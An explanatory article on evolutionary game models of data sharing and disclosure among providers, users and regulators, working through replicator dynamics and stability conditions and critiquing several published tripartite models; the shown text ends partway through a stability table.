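# Evolutionary game models of data sharing and information disclosure among providers, users and regulators

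## Why data sharing is modelled as a game among changing populations

Evolutionary game models of data sharing describe mathematically when organisations and people release data to one another, and what a government can do to make them release more. Many have two parties, and the fuller ones have three: a provider, who holds data and may release it; a user, who may take up the data or consent to its use; and a regulator, who may inspect, fine and reward. The models treat each party as a large population whose members switch, a few at a time, to whichever option has been working better, and the modeller works out where the switching stops.

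Copying data costs almost nothing, and one firm can use a dataset without limiting another's use, so the gains from a release spread widely while the provider bears the burdens of sharing. *A Tripartite Evolutionary Game Analysis of Enterprise Data Sharing Under Government Regulations* (2025) lists these burdens from earlier research: incompatible formats, expensive platforms, possible leaks of customer lists or trade secrets, and disputes over who owns data that several firms helped to generate. It also cites an investigation in which most companies were reluctant to share, and the willing ones released only a small part of their data.

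A government can press providers to share data, but doing so also costs money. Models such as the one in *Open Data in the Digital Economy* (Li, Pi and colleagues, 2025) therefore include the regulator's costs and let it choose whether to enforce. That choice depends on its payoff, meaning the net gain a party gets from an option, given what the others do.

### A sharing game in numbers

*Data sharing games* (Gallego, Naveiro and colleagues, 2021) reduces the problem to two parties, a citizen who provides data and a large company or public body that uses it. The provider can cooperate by supplying genuine data, or defect by supplying false data or none. The user can cooperate by paying for the data and protecting it, or defect by failing to do so. In each cell below, the provider's payoff comes first.

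| | User cooperates | User defects |
|---|---|---|
| Provider cooperates | 5, 5 | 0, 6 |
| Provider defects | 6, 0 | 1, 1 |

A Nash equilibrium is a combination of options from which no party can gain by changing its own option alone. It is strict if any party that makes such a change ends up worse off. Mutual cooperation is not an equilibrium, because a provider that defects alone raises its payoff from 5 to 6. Mutual defection is a strict equilibrium, because a party that cooperates alone lowers its payoff from 1 to 0. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma, in which the only equilibrium gives each party 1, although mutual cooperation would give each 5.

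Suppose a regulator pays both parties a bonus when both cooperate. With a bonus of 2, each party gets 7 if both cooperate, while a party that defects alone gets 6, so mutual cooperation becomes a strict equilibrium. Mutual defection also remains a strict equilibrium, because a party that cooperates alone gets no bonus. With a bonus of 1, both cooperating and defecting alone yield 6, so mutual cooperation is an equilibrium but not a strict one.

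Suppose the regulator instead taxes a fraction t of a defector's payoff and splits the revenue evenly between the two parties. A lone defector then receives 6 − 3t and its cooperating partner receives 3t. Once t exceeds one third, cooperating gives each party a higher payoff whatever the other does, so mutual defection is no longer an equilibrium.

Gallego and colleagues also ran the game with learning programs over 1,000 turns. Without a regulator, both programs ended up defecting. A third program, acting as regulator, could set any tax up to one half and raised the average payoff to about 3. A steady tax above one third would have favoured cooperation throughout, so the shortfall probably came from how the regulator learned its rate. When the regulator added a bonus for the first 500 turns, the players kept cooperating after the bonus stopped. Without the tax, cooperation failed even with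 high bonuses.

Some of these programs remembered what the other side had done. A provider learned to cooperate with a user that copied its previous move only if the provider remembered the last turn. Evolutionary models leave out such repeated relationships. Friedman (1991), in *Evolutionary Games in Economics*, describes their natural setting as anonymous dealing, in which players cannot recognise partners they have met before.

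### From one pair to whole populations

An evolutionary model replaces the citizen with a large population of providers, a share x of whom cooperate, and the company with a population of users, a share y of whom cooperate. A rule for how x and y change completes the model.

The standard rule comes from Taylor and Jonker (1978), in *Evolutionarily Stable Strategies and Game Dynamics*, who had breeding animals in mind. Let the number of cooperating providers grow at a rate equal to their payoff U₁, and the number of defecting providers at a rate equal to theirs, U₂. Differentiating the share x then gives

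x' = x(U₁ − Ū), where Ū = xU₁ + (1 − x)U₂.

Here x' is the rate of change of x, and Ū is the population's average payoff. Because U₁ − Ū equals (1 − x)(U₁ − U₂), the rule becomes

x' = x(1 − x)(U₁ − U₂).

This is the replicator equation for two options: an option's share grows in proportion to how far its payoff exceeds the average.

Imitation among firms can lead to the same equation as biological reproduction. Suppose each provider occasionally compares itself with another chosen at random and, if the other earns more, copies its strategy with a probability proportional to the difference in earnings. Cooperators and defectors meet at a rate proportional to x(1 − x), and providers switch only to the strategy that earns more. *Evolutionary Game Dynamics* (Hofbauer and Sigmund, 2003) shows that this copying rule yields the replicator equation, up to a constant that sets the speed.

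In the game above, a cooperating provider earns 5y on average and a defecting one earns 6y + (1 − y), or 5y + 1. Cooperating earns 1 less than defecting whatever the users do, so x' = −x(1 − x). If 90% of providers cooperate at the start, about 6% still do after five units of time.

With the bonus of 2, the difference becomes 2y − 1 for providers and 2x − 1 for users. Cooperation now grows on one side whenever more than half of the other side cooperates. The system has two stable states, full cooperation and no cooperation, meaning that it returns to either one after any small disturbance. Both are corners, states in which everyone in each population does the same thing. The set of starting points that lead to a stable state is its basin of attraction, and here the line x + y = 1 separates the two basins. If 80% of providers and 30% of users cooperate at the start, both populations end in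 full cooperation. If only 60% of providers do, with the same share of users, cooperation dies out.

A regulator adds a third population, of which a share z is active. The system is then

x' = x(1 − x)A, y' = y(1 − y)B, z' = z(1 − z)C,

where A, B and C are the payoff differences for providers, users and regulators. A depends on y and z, B on x and z, and C on x and y. No population's payoff difference contains its own share, because providers deal with users and regulators and never with each other. A good deal follows from that.

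### Testing a corner by hand

Suppose only active regulators pay the bonus of 2. An active regulator nets 2 when the provider and user both cooperate and loses 1 otherwise, while an inactive one gets 0. These regulator payoffs are invented for illustration. Together, these assumptions give A = 2yz − 1, B = 2xz − 1 and C = 3xy − 1.

The eigenvalue test shows whether a corner is stable. It uses the Jacobian matrix, the three-by-three table of how each rate of change responds to a small change in each share. The real parts of the matrix's eigenvalues are the rates at which small deviations from the corner grow or shrink. The corner is stable if all the real parts are negative, because every small deviation then dies away, and unstable if any is positive.

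Corners make the arithmetic easy. The entries off the diagonal all carry a factor x(1 − x), y(1 − y) or z(1 − z), and at a corner those factors are zero. The eigenvalues are then the diagonal entries themselves: (1 − 2x)A, (1 − 2y)B and (1 − 2z)C. Writing corners in the order provider, user, regulator:

| Corner | A, B, C | Eigenvalues | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| (1,1,1) | 1, 1, 2 | −1, −1, −2 | stable |
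| (0,0,0) | −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | stable |
| (1,1,0) | −1, −1, 2 | 1, 1, 2 | unstable |

At (1,1,0) everyone shares and no regulator is active, so a provider that defects raises its payoff from 5 to 6. That gain of 1 is the first eigenvalue. At any corner, each eigenvalue is what a member of one population would gain by switching alone, so the eigenvalue test checks whether the corner is a strict Nash equilibrium. Hofbauer and Sigmund give the general result that, for any number of distinct populations, a resting point is a stable state exactly when it is a strict Nash equilibrium. Readers can therefore check a claimed stable corner by subtracting payoffs in the table. If switching would leave a member's payoff unchanged, the eigenvalue is zero and the eigenvalue test alone is inconclusive, but the general result implies that the corner is not a stable state.

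### Why a mixed state cannot be stable

These models cannot produce a stable state in which only some providers share, say 60%, even though real populations are seldom unanimous.

A fully mixed state is a resting point with every share strictly between 0 and 1. For it to be at rest, A, B and C must all be zero. The first diagonal entry of the Jacobian is, in full,

(1 − 2x)A + x(1 − x)·∂A/∂x.

The first term is zero because A is zero at the mixed state, and the second is zero because A does not contain x. The other two diagonal entries are zero for the same reasons, so the diagonal sums to zero. The eigenvalues of a matrix add up to the sum of its diagonal, so these three eigenvalues sum to zero and cannot all have negative real parts. Li and colleagues use this argument to rule out the mixed state of their model.

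The regulator example has one such state, at x = y ≈ 0.58 and z ≈ 0.87. Its eigenvalues are about 0.61, −0.19 and −0.42, which sum to zero. Because one is positive, a small disturbance can move the system away from this state, toward full sharing or none.

If all the eigenvalues have real part zero, the eigenvalue test cannot tell a stable point from an unstable one, so their sum does not settle whether the point is stable. Dividing all three rates by x(1 − x)y(1 − y)z(1 − z) changes how fast the system moves along its paths but not the paths themselves. After the division, no population's rate depends on its own share, so the flow preserves volume, and the paths that start near a point cannot all converge to it. *Evolutionary dynamics for bimatrix games* (Hofbauer, 1996), which treats the two-population case, compares the motion to that of a particle in an incompressible fluid.

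The populations can cycle without settling. In Friedman's example, buyers decide whether to inspect goods and sellers decide whether to cheat. More inspection makes cheating unprofitable, and less cheating makes inspection pointless, so the shares of inspecting buyers and cheating sellers cycle endlessly around one half. No corner, where everyone in each population makes the same choice, is stable in this game, so checking only the corners would find no stable state. Hofbauer advises against simulating these equations with ordinary numerical solvers, because they do not conserve the quantities that keep the orbits closed. Taylor and Jonker found that a state that is stable in continuous time can become unstable when the population changes in discrete generations, because each step overshoots.

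The other possibility is that a tie in payoffs makes every point along an edge a resting point. In the two-party game with a bonus of exactly 1, for example, the providers' payoff difference is y − 1. When every user cooperates, providers are indifferent, so x can rest at any value. None of these points is stable, because once a few providers and users defect, both shares fall to zero in fixed proportion to each other.

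A whole edge can also attract the system. Suppose withholding always pays providers more, and users gain or lose nothing by looking for data that nobody releases. Providers then shift to withholding, and the share of users still looking settles at whatever level it has reached by then. No single point on that edge is a stable state, but the system returns to the edge after any small disturbance. Balkenborg (1994), in *Strictness and Evolutionary Stability*, calls such collections strict equilibrium sets, and Ritzberger and Weibull (1993), in *Evolutionary Selection in Normal Form Games*, study the stability of whole boundary faces. A model with this kind of edge firmly predicts that no data will flow, but the share of users who keep looking depends on the system's history.

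All of this depends on leaving each population's own share out of its payoff differences, which rules out a stable mixture. Friedman notes that if widespread inspection imposes costs on the buyers themselves, with a similar effect among sellers, the central point of the buyer and seller game becomes stable. Data could behave the same way. The tenth hospital to release similar records may gain less than the first did, and this crowding puts negative numbers on the diagonal, making a stable mixture possible. *Dynamical stability of evolutionarily stable strategy in asymmetric games* (2024) compares definitions that theorists devised to admit mixed stable states, so the idea is not unusual.

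### Where the method came from

These models began with Maynard Smith and Price (1973), who tried to explain in *The Logic of Animal Conflict* why rivals of the same species so often fight with restraint. They simulated 2,000 contests for each pairing of five fighting styles. All-out aggression did badly in a population of aggressors, while a style that fought mildly but hit back when attacked remained competitive. They called a strategy evolutionarily stable, or an ESS, if no mutant could do better once most of the population had adopted it.

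That definition does not describe how a population changes over time. Taylor and Jonker supplied an equation that does, and proved that, apart from degenerate cases, an ESS is a stable state of it. They also gave a game with three options in which a mixture is dynamically stable but is not an ESS, so the converse does not hold.

Both papers deal with a single population. Selten's *A Note on Evolutionarily Stable Strategies in Asymmetric Animal Conflicts* (1988, reprinted from 1980) analyses contests between animals in different roles, such as owner and intruder. If the two opponents always have different roles, an evolutionarily stable strategy (ESS) must be pure. Hofbauer describes the absence of interior attractors as the dynamic equivalent of Selten's result. Applied papers on data sharing usually call any stable corner an ESS. This does little harm when there are several distinct populations,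 because the stable corners and the ESSs are then both the strict Nash equilibria.

Friedman applied the approach to economics, using several populations and replacing inheritance with learning and imitation. He also sketched a version of the buyer and seller game with regulators as a third population. With plausible payoffs, buyers eventually stop inspecting, while cheating by sellers and activity by regulators rise and fall in linked cycles.

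Much of the later work on data comes from China, where official policy treats data as a factor of production alongside land, labour and capital. *A Tripartite Evolutionary Game Analysis* reviews earlier models of government data, manufacturing firms, supply chains and COVID-19 information, and sets its own parameters in light of Chinese policy and the circumstances of Chinese enterprises. This setting helps explain why the third player is so often a government that can impose fines and grant subsidies. How well the models apply elsewhere depends partly on whether the local regulator has the same powers and the same freedom to do nothing.

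### What "bounded rationality" means here

Nearly every applied paper says that its players have bounded rationality. Li and colleagues explain that this means players do not know each other's strategies and are influenced by the results of the previous stage. Mathematically, bounded rationality is represented by the replicator equation, in which players copy strategies that have done well rather than plan ahead or work out the equilibrium. A strategy that nobody uses therefore never comes back, because there is nobody to copy. This is a strong assumption for modelling a policy meant to start sharing from nothing.

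The exact copying rule matters less for the stability of corners, where everyone in each population makes the same choice, than for basins of attraction, speeds of convergence and cycles. Hofbauer and Sigmund report that strict Nash equilibria stay stable under any smooth imitation process in which options with higher payoffs grow faster. But the centre of a cyclic game with two options per side becomes stable if each imitator observes two or more others instead of one.

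An evolutionary game model fits best where many similar decision-makers can see one another's results. Thousands of small manufacturers deciding whether to join a data platform come close to this, as do city governments that compare their open-data portals. The model fits citizens less well, because they can see that their neighbours accept an app's terms but rarely see how accepting helped or harmed those neighbours, and the harm from a leak may arrive years later.

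A national regulator fits the population model worst, because there is usually only one. The share z must then mean something else, perhaps the fraction of local offices that enforce or the probability that a single agency inspects. Friedman allows that the evolving state could stand for one individual's changing mixed strategy, but warns that this reading raises deep issues about rationality. An agency with lawyers, a budget and a statute can look ahead, announce a policy and stick to it even in years when enforcement brings no net benefit. Two large firms that trade data every month can remember and retaliate, so they resemble the learning programs of Gallego and colleagues more than a population of strangers.

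## Choosing the parties and what each can do

Before writing any payoffs, a modeller decides which groups to treat as populations and what options each has. These decisions partly determine the results, because a model can only reach combinations of options that its author has listed. Two models of company environmental reporting include different parties. *Research on evolutionary game of environmental accounting information disclosure* (Qi, Yao and Liu, 2021) models enterprises, investors and the media, with no government that could impose fines. *Punishment or reward?* (Cai, Wang and colleagues, 2025) models enterprises, the government and the public. It can compare fines with subsidies, but it leaves out investors, who might move their money elsewhere.

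### The provider's options

In most published models, the provider has one of three pairs of options: share or withhold data, supply high- or low-quality data, or report truthfully or falsely. Models of open data and of exchange between firms usually use the first pair. All released data in these models is genuine, so a rule that forces release can never lead providers to release worthless data. In models that use either of the other pairs, every provider releases something, so no policy can cause providers to withhold data. Gallego and colleagues classify both supplying false data and supplying none as "defect", although a user may mind being misled much more than getting no data.

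In *Tripartite evolutionary game analysis of medical data governance*, Liu, Gong and Liu (2026) study medical institutions that supply data, agencies that assess it, and a government. They write that an institution can disclose accurate data, withhold data or falsify it, but their model includes only accurate disclosure and falsification.

One of the four numerical scenarios shows how much the missing option matters. Under strong regulation and with an honest assessor, an institution that supplies true data earns 10,000 yuan but bears a leakage risk of 30,000, for a net loss of 20,000. One that supplies false data earns 130,000 yuan and pays a fine of 70,000, for a net gain of 60,000. With only these two options, a fine above 150,000 yuan makes supplying true data the better choice, and full honesty becomes a stable state.

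If institutions can also withhold data, and withholding earns 0, a fine above 13 still ends falsification. But institutions then withhold, because releasing true data earns −2. No fine on false data, however large, will get them to release true data unless the revenue from true data rises above 3.

*Modeling and optimization of data trading supply chain regulatory strategies* (Yang, Jia and colleagues, 2026) also gives providers no option to stop selling. They can only choose whether to sell high- or low-quality data through a market. In one scenario, a provider loses 4 on good data and at least 2 on poor data, and the system settles on poor data, whereas a real provider would stop selling.

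In a 2025 model of environmental, social and governance (ESG) reporting, Qi, Gao and colleagues let listed companies choose between ESG disclosure and traditional disclosure. They set out to study greenwashing (exaggerated or false green claims), among other problems, but companies in the model cannot choose whether to greenwash. The model instead fixes the degree of greenwashing and includes a fine that increases with it. If the fine falls on companies that choose ESG disclosure, as the assumptions suggest, raising it discourages ESG disclosure and cannot make any report more honest.

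Keeping all three options does not add much work. The shares of institutions that tell the truth, withhold and falsify add up to one, so the modeller tracks two numbers for that population instead of one. A three-party model then has 12 corners instead of 8. The modeller can still test each corner by subtracting payoffs, but must check two possible switches for the institution.

### Company environmental reports

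Cai and colleagues start from China's mandatory environmental disclosure policy of February 2022. Their simulations vary the starting shares, subsidies, penalties and incentives for the public, and add random shocks to the equations. Penalties worked better than subsidies, and public participation partly replaced active government regulation. The public's choice was sensitive to how much firms gained directly from low-quality disclosure.

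A fine of 5 for poor disclosure and a subsidy of 5 for good disclosure give a firm the same incentive to disclose well. If penalties work better than equal-sized subsidies in a model, the difference must come from elsewhere in the model, most likely from the government, which collects the fines and pays the subsidies.

The environment ministry's 2021 measures on corporate environmental disclosure (生态环境部, *企业环境信息依法披露管理办法*) cover major polluters and firms under compulsory clean-production audits. Other listed companies and bond issuers are covered only if the authorities punished them for environmental violations the year before, for example with a fine of at least 100,000 yuan, and they then remain covered for three years. A model whose population is all listed companies would therefore include many that the measures do not cover.

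The measures also treat failing to report and reporting falsely as separate violations with the same fine, 10,000 to 100,000 yuan. False reports are harder to detect than missing ones. If inspectors catch one false report in five, a firm that files one would pay an average of 20,000 yuan at the top fine, while a firm that files nothing would pay the full 100,000. A firm with something to hide then has a reason to file a false report, and a model that only lets firms choose between high and low quality cannot represent this.

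Other provisions support including the public as a party. Anyone may report a violation, and the authority must check the report and keep the informant's identity confidential. Officials who neglect their supervisory duties face discipline, so the government also has something to lose by doing nothing.

Under Shenzhen's schedule of fines for the measures, *《企业环境信息依法披露管理办法》行政处罚裁量标准* (2022), a firm caught with missing or false items must also choose whether to correct them. In the lowest band, it pays 10,000 yuan if it corrects them in time and 30,000 if it refuses. In the highest band, it pays 50,000 or 100,000. Even the top fine may not worry a large company. Huld, in *China ESG Reporting*, argues that damage to its corporate credit record would hurt it much more, partly because it could miss out on government contracts. A model that includes only the statutory fine will therefore understate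 the penalty for such firms.

### Assessors who can take bribes

When the public cannot judge a report's quality, a government may rely on a professional assessor, who may take bribes. Liu and colleagues build their model around this possibility. If the institution supplies false data and the assessor approves them, the institution gains Rₘ and pays the assessor a bribe B. Under strong regulation, the institution and the assessor also each pay a collusion penalty P, so the government collects 2P. The government gains reputation E when it regulates strongly and both other parties are honest, and loses reputation F when it regulates weakly and they collude.

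The institution's payoffs in the first scenario are as follows.

| Data | Assessor | Strong regulation | Weak regulation |
|---|---|---|---|
| True | honest or dishonest | 9 | 13 |
| False | honest | −1 | 8 |
| False | bribed | −9 | 3 |

Providing true data earns more under weak regulation because the government in this model pays rewards only when it regulates weakly and imposes fines only when it regulates strongly. This assumption is odd because a government that starts inspecting also stops rewarding honesty.

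A bigger problem in the last two rows is that an institution would have no reason to pay the bribe. In all four scenarios, an institution with false data does better with an honest assessor than with a bribed one, because the honest assessor does nothing to stop it from making money from that data.

The scenarios end at (1,1,1), (1,0,1), (0,0,1) and (0,1,1), where the coordinates represent the government, institution and assessor in that order, and 1 means strong regulation for the government and honesty for the other two. The assessor ends up honest in every scenario, and none ends in collusion, the model's main claimed novelty.

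They then vary six parameters from the first scenario, including the three penalties, and report that heavier penalties speed up the move to honesty. Penalties could hardly have had any other effect in that scenario, because even without them institutions net at least 9 from true data and at most 8 from false data, while an honest assessor nets at least 8 and a dishonest one at most 6. Of the six parameters, only the institution's revenue from true data changes where the system ends up. When that revenue is below 2, institutions falsify data even under strong regulation.

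An algebra error also affects the conditions for collusion. With a share x of governments regulating strongly, the honest assessor's average payoff should weight the two regimes by x and 1 − x, but the published equation uses 1 + x instead of 1 − x. When all regulation is strong, this gives the honest assessor a payoff of 34 instead of 8. Correcting the error leaves the four end states unchanged. With the first scenario's other values, however, it lowers the bribe threshold for collusion under strong regulation from 47 to 21.

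Such a bribe would be worthwhile for the institution only if it gained more than 42 from colluding: 21 to cover the bribe, 12 for its penalty and 9 for the honest income it gives up. In the scenario, it gains 10. With a gain of 44 and a bribe of 22, collusion under strong regulation would be stable, because neither colluder could do better by turning honest alone. Full honesty would also be stable. This is the most important case to examine in a model of collusion, since an official who wants to end the collusion would have to shift both sides together.

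### Adding a market and its buyers

In the data-trading model of Yang and colleagues, the market replaces the assessor and buyers form a fourth population. Providers sell good or poor data, markets inspect strictly or leniently, regulators enforce strongly or routinely, and buyers either study the market's quality information carefully or trust it. Yang and colleagues set the model's 22 parameters from industry practice and expert advice.

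Strict inspection matters here because it denies a seller of poor data its revenue of 10. Careful buyers also matter, because a provider loses 10 in reputation when one exposes it. In the baseline, good data cost 4 to provide, while poor data cost 2 plus 1.5 to win over the market, so a provider saves 0.5 by selling poor data. By the paper's equations, good data pay better once more than 5% of buyers are careful, even if markets are lenient and regulation is routine.

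But buyers gain from care only when poor data reach them. Once the data are good, checking has a cost and no benefit, so buyers go back to trusting providers, who then have less reason to stay honest. A state with good data and careful buyers therefore cannot be stable in this model.

The paper lists five possible stable states and simulates the three with strong regulation. The digits below stand for the provider, market, regulator and buyer, in that order, with 1 for good data, strict inspection, strong regulation and careful analysis.

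| State | Outcome | Check against the scenario's own values |
|---|---|---|
| (0,0,1,0) | poor data, trusting buyers | stable by the paper's equations |
| (0,0,1,1) | poor data, careful buyers | stable if careful analysis costs less than 5 |
| (1,0,1,0) | good data, trusting buyers | unstable |

The only state with good data is unstable because the regulator gains by relaxing. Switching from strong regulation, which costs 8, to routine regulation, which costs 2, saves 6 and gives up only the fine of 5 on markets that inspect leniently, for a net gain of 1. Providing poor data then becomes profitable again, fines become worth collecting, and the regulator returns to strong regulation. With these values, none of the 16 corners is stable. (The paper's table omits one corner, (0,1,1,1), which is also unstable.) A fine above 6 on lenient markets, or a cost of strong regulation below 7, would make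 the state with good data stable.

So strong regulation can still sustain good data, but only with different parameter values. Yang and colleagues also find the cycling in other runs, where data quality rises and falls repeatedly when strong regulation costs 8 or 10. When it costs 2, they report that the system settles at (1,1,1,0), with strict markets and trusting buyers.

When strong regulation costs 2, however, it costs no more than routine regulation, so regulators are indifferent between the two when everyone else behaves. The share of regulators choosing strong regulation can then stay at any level above the 80% needed to keep markets strict. Good data last in this run, but only because it removes the extra cost of strong regulation.

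As the fine on providers rose from 5 to 20 to 80, drops in quality became rarer and smaller but did not stop. Raising the fine on markets from 0 to 20 had a clearer effect, with providers settling on good data and buyers on trust. Yang and colleagues conclude that punishing the market generally works better than making bribery more expensive. This is largely because the market can cut off a provider's revenue, which Liu and colleagues' honest assessors cannot do.

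### A government above the regulator

Yang and colleagues also let careful buyers complain to a higher-level government, which may punish a negligent regulator. The higher government makes no choices in this model, and its punishment is just a number in the regulator's payoff. *Dynamic Tripartite Governance in data security* (Wang, Zou and colleagues, 2025) instead includes two tiers of government as players.

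Grassroots governments hold data and choose whether to secure them. Third-party inspectors either supervise properly or sell a favourable report. Local governments choose whether to supervise the other two. The model includes the department above the local governments only through a fine. States below are written in the order grassroots government, inspector, local government.

In the first set of values, in units of 100,000 yuan, securing data costs a grassroots government 45 and brings a benefit of 40. Neglect costs it 25 in compensation and makeshift measures, plus a bribe of 20 if the inspector is corrupt. The local government can fine a negligent grassroots government 15 and a negligent inspector 8, and it pays them rewards of 7 and 4, respectively, for doing their jobs. Supervision costs the local government 8.

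The system settles at (1,1,0), where data is secured, inspectors are at work and local governments are idle. This state is stable whenever the cost of securing data, here 45, is less than the benefit plus the costs of neglect, here 65. The condition does not depend on fines or rewards.

That reassuring result depends largely on the inspector's payoff. Proper inspection costs nothing in the model, while an inspector who shirks bears a cost of 10 even when nobody offers a bribe. If honest inspection cost more than 10, inspectors would stop as soon as local governments did, and (1,1,0) would no longer be stable.

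Wang and colleagues use a second set of values to illustrate two stable states, (1,1,0) and (0,0,1). In the second, local governments supervise but nobody else complies. The values narrowly miss the required condition. When local governments supervise and inspectors are corrupt, a grassroots government has a net payoff of −2 whether or not it secures its data, so one eigenvalue is exactly zero. The share that secures data can therefore stay at any level below 36%. Raising the cost of securing data from 45 to 46 would produce the two stable states that Wang and colleagues describe.

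The superior department's fine has little influence despite the department's place in the hierarchy, because it applies only when grassroots governments, inspectors and local governments all neglect their duties. A local government in that situation already gains by supervising. In the first set of values, it collects 23 in fines at a cost of 8. Setting the superior's fine to zero would leave the stable states unchanged in either set, and raising it from 20 to 40 to 60 in the runs only speeds up the response. If the superior also fined local governments for idleness when data were secure, the fine would have to exceed 19, the cost of supervision plus the two rewards, to keep them supervising, so a fine of 40 would be enough.

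The paper recommends that local governments adjust rewards and penalties as the other parties' compliance changes. It cites carbon emissions and drug safety as areas where governments already do this, and concludes that such adjustment speeds convergence. However, its simulations compare amounts that stay fixed within each run, such as inspector fines of 8, 18 and 28. They do show that local governments give up supervision more quickly when rewards are larger, because local governments pay for them.

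If the fine fell as more grassroots governments complied, the payoff difference between securing their data and not securing it would depend on the share already complying. This could affect where the system settles as well as how fast it changes. It might settle with, say, 70% of these governments securing their data.

### When a party earns its place

A party belongs in the model if switching its option, while everyone else's options stay fixed, changes another party's best option in at least one combination. Otherwise, a fixed cost or benefit can replace the party without changing what the others settle on.

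Data buyers belong in the model because a few careful ones can make good data profitable to supply. Corrupt inspectors belong in it too, because they can change whether a grassroots government benefits from securing its data. In the second set of values, with local governments idle, a grassroots government that secures its data gains 5 if the inspector is honest and loses 10 if the inspector is corrupt.

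The assessors in Liu and colleagues' model have little effect on the other parties' best options. In each of the four scenarios, the institution's best option is the same whatever the assessor does, and the assessor's choice reverses the government's only in the third. This is due more to the payoffs than to the choice of party. Suppose that, in the scenario where institutions earn 13 from false data, an honest assessor could keep such data off the market and cut that income to 0. Under strong regulation, the assessor's choice would then change the institution's best option. The institution would get −2 from true data in either case, but false data would bring it −7 with an honest assessor and 0 with a bribed one.

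A party that doesn't qualify as a population in the model may still matter when judging the outcome. For example, patients are harmed when their records leak, even if they have no say in the release. The modeller can report their losses at each stable state without treating them as a population.

Each added party makes the model more work to analyse. With n parties and two options each, there are 2ⁿ corners, and checking them all takes n × 2ⁿ⁻¹ payoff comparisons. Each comparison covers two corners, because a party's gain from switching in one direction is its loss from switching back. Two parties need 4 comparisons, three need 12, four need 32 and five need 80.

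| Model | Parties | Corners | Comparisons | Parameters | Parameters that cancel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 3 | 8 | 12 | 15 | 3 |
| Liu and colleagues | 3 | 8 | 12 | 18 | 0 |
| Yang and colleagues | 4 | 16 | 32 | 22 | 5 |

A parameter cancels out when a party receives the same amount whichever option it chooses. For example, Yang and colleagues credit the regulator with a social benefit of 10 whenever data are good. The regulator receives this benefit under both strong and routine regulation, so it doesn't affect any decision. Removing such terms early means they don't have to be estimated.

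Some studies split the problem into smaller games to limit the number of comparisons. The ESG model has one game between the government and listed companies and another between listed companies and investors. This takes 8 comparisons instead of 12, but it can miss cases where two influences work only together. Suppose disclosure costs a company 5, a subsidy is worth 3 and new investment is worth 3. The company refuses in each separate game, where it can gain only 3, but discloses when all three parties are present and it can gain 6. In a further model from the same study, where the government moves first, subsidies to investors improve companies' ESG performance more than subsidies paid directly to the companies.

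## A complete example: open data with providers, users and a regulator

Li and colleagues' model of open data, published in *IEEE Transactions on Computational Social Systems* in 2024, is small enough to work through in full. Its stability conditions follow correctly from its payoffs, but the payoffs are more doubtful.

The providers are governments, organisations and firms that publish data for anyone to use. Each provider releases either high-quality ("good") or low-quality ("poor") data. Each user takes the data or declines it, and each regulator regulates or stays idle. A share x of providers release good data, a share y of users take data, and a share z of regulators regulate. Corners are written (x, y, z), so (1,1,1) is full cooperation, where all providers release good data, all users take it and all regulators regulate.

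### What each party gains and loses

The values in the last column are those that Li and colleagues use to illustrate full cooperation.

| Term | Meaning | Value |
|---|---|---|
| C₁ | provider's cost of preparing good data (poor data costs nothing) | 8 |
| C₂ | user's cost of acquiring data of either quality | 6 |
| C₃ | regulator's cost of regulating | 7 |
| V₁, V₂ | value of good data and of poor data | 10, 8 |
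| α | user's data-mining capability, the share of that value it can extract | 0.7 |
| R₁ | benefit that provider and user each get when the user takes good data | 4 |
| L₁ | provider's loss of credibility when a user takes poor data | 4 |
| L₂ | user's loss from declining good data that competitors exploit | 3 |
| P | regulator's income for regulating | 9 |
| R₂ | regulator's extra reward when users take good data under regulation | 5 |
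| F | reward or fine under regulation | 4 |

An active regulator gives a provider F for good data and fines it F for poor data. It also gives a user F for taking data and fines it F for declining. Combining these terms gives the payoffs below.

| Provider, user, regulator | Provider's payoff | User's payoff | Regulator's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| good, takes, active | R₁ + F − C₁ = 0 | R₁ + F + αV₁ − C₂ = 9 | P + R₂ − C₃ = 7 |
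| good, declines, active | F − C₁ = −4 | −F − L₂ = −7 | P − C₃ = 2 |
| poor, takes, active | −F − L₁ = −8 | F + αV₂ − C₂ = 3.6 | P − C₃ = 2 |
| poor, declines, active | −F = −4 | −F = −4 | P − C₃ = 2 |
| good, takes, idle | R₁ − C₁ = −4 | R₁ + αV₁ − C₂ = 5 | 0 |
| good, declines, idle | −C₁ = −8 | −L₂ = −3 | 0 |
| poor, takes, idle | −L₁ = −4 | αV₂ − C₂ = −0.4 | 0 |
| poor, declines, idle | 0 | 0 | 0 |

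Under full cooperation, the user and the regulator take all the gains. The provider only breaks even, as it would if nobody did anything.

### From payoffs to three equations

A provider meets a user who takes data with probability y and an active regulator with probability z. Weighting the four good-data payoffs by these probabilities gives the expected payoff of good data:

yz(R₁ + F − C₁) + (1 − y)z(F − C₁) + y(1 − z)(R₁ − C₁) + (1 − y)(1 − z)(−C₁) = zF + yR₁ − C₁.

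The same calculation gives the other expected payoffs.

| Option | Expected payoff |
|---|---|
| Provider releases good data | zF + yR₁ − C₁ |
| Provider releases poor data | −zF − yL₁ |
| User takes data | zF + xR₁ + xα(V₁ − V₂) + αV₂ − C₂ |
| User declines data | −zF − xL₂ |
| Regulator is active | xyR₂ + P − C₃ |
| Regulator is idle | 0 |

Subtracting the second payoff in each pair from the first gives the payoff differences A, B and C, and so the three replicator equations:

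x' = x(1 − x)[2zF + y(R₁ + L₁) − C₁]

y' = y(1 − y)[2zF + x(R₁ + L₂ + α(V₁ − V₂)) + αV₂ − C₂]

z' = z(1 − z)[xyR₂ + P − C₃]

F appears doubled because, under regulation, a provider that switches from poor to good data stops paying a fine of F and starts receiving a reward of F. Together, these changes raise its payoff by 2F, which is 8 when F is 4.

Each party's 2F is its own reward plus its own fine. In their conclusions, Li and colleagues describe 2F as twice the rewards or penalties for both providers and users, which could be misread to mean that the 2 counts the two parties.

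### When each corner is stable

A corner is stable if every party would lose by switching alone, so each condition below compares two payoffs of the same party.

| Corner | Provider's condition | User's condition | Regulator's condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0,0,0) | C₁ > 0 | αV₂ < C₂ | P < C₃ |
| (0,0,1) | 2F < C₁ | 2F + αV₂ < C₂ | P > C₃ |
| (0,1,0) | R₁ + L₁ < C₁ | αV₂ > C₂ | P < C₃ |
| (0,1,1) | 2F + R₁ + L₁ < C₁ | 2F + αV₂ > C₂ | P > C₃ |
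| (1,0,0) | C₁ < 0 | R₁ + L₂ + αV₁ < C₂ | P < C₃ |
| (1,0,1) | 2F > C₁ | 2F + R₁ + L₂ + αV₁ < C₂ | P > C₃ |
| (1,1,0) | R₁ + L₁ > C₁ | R₁ + L₂ + αV₁ > C₂ | P + R₂ < C₃ |
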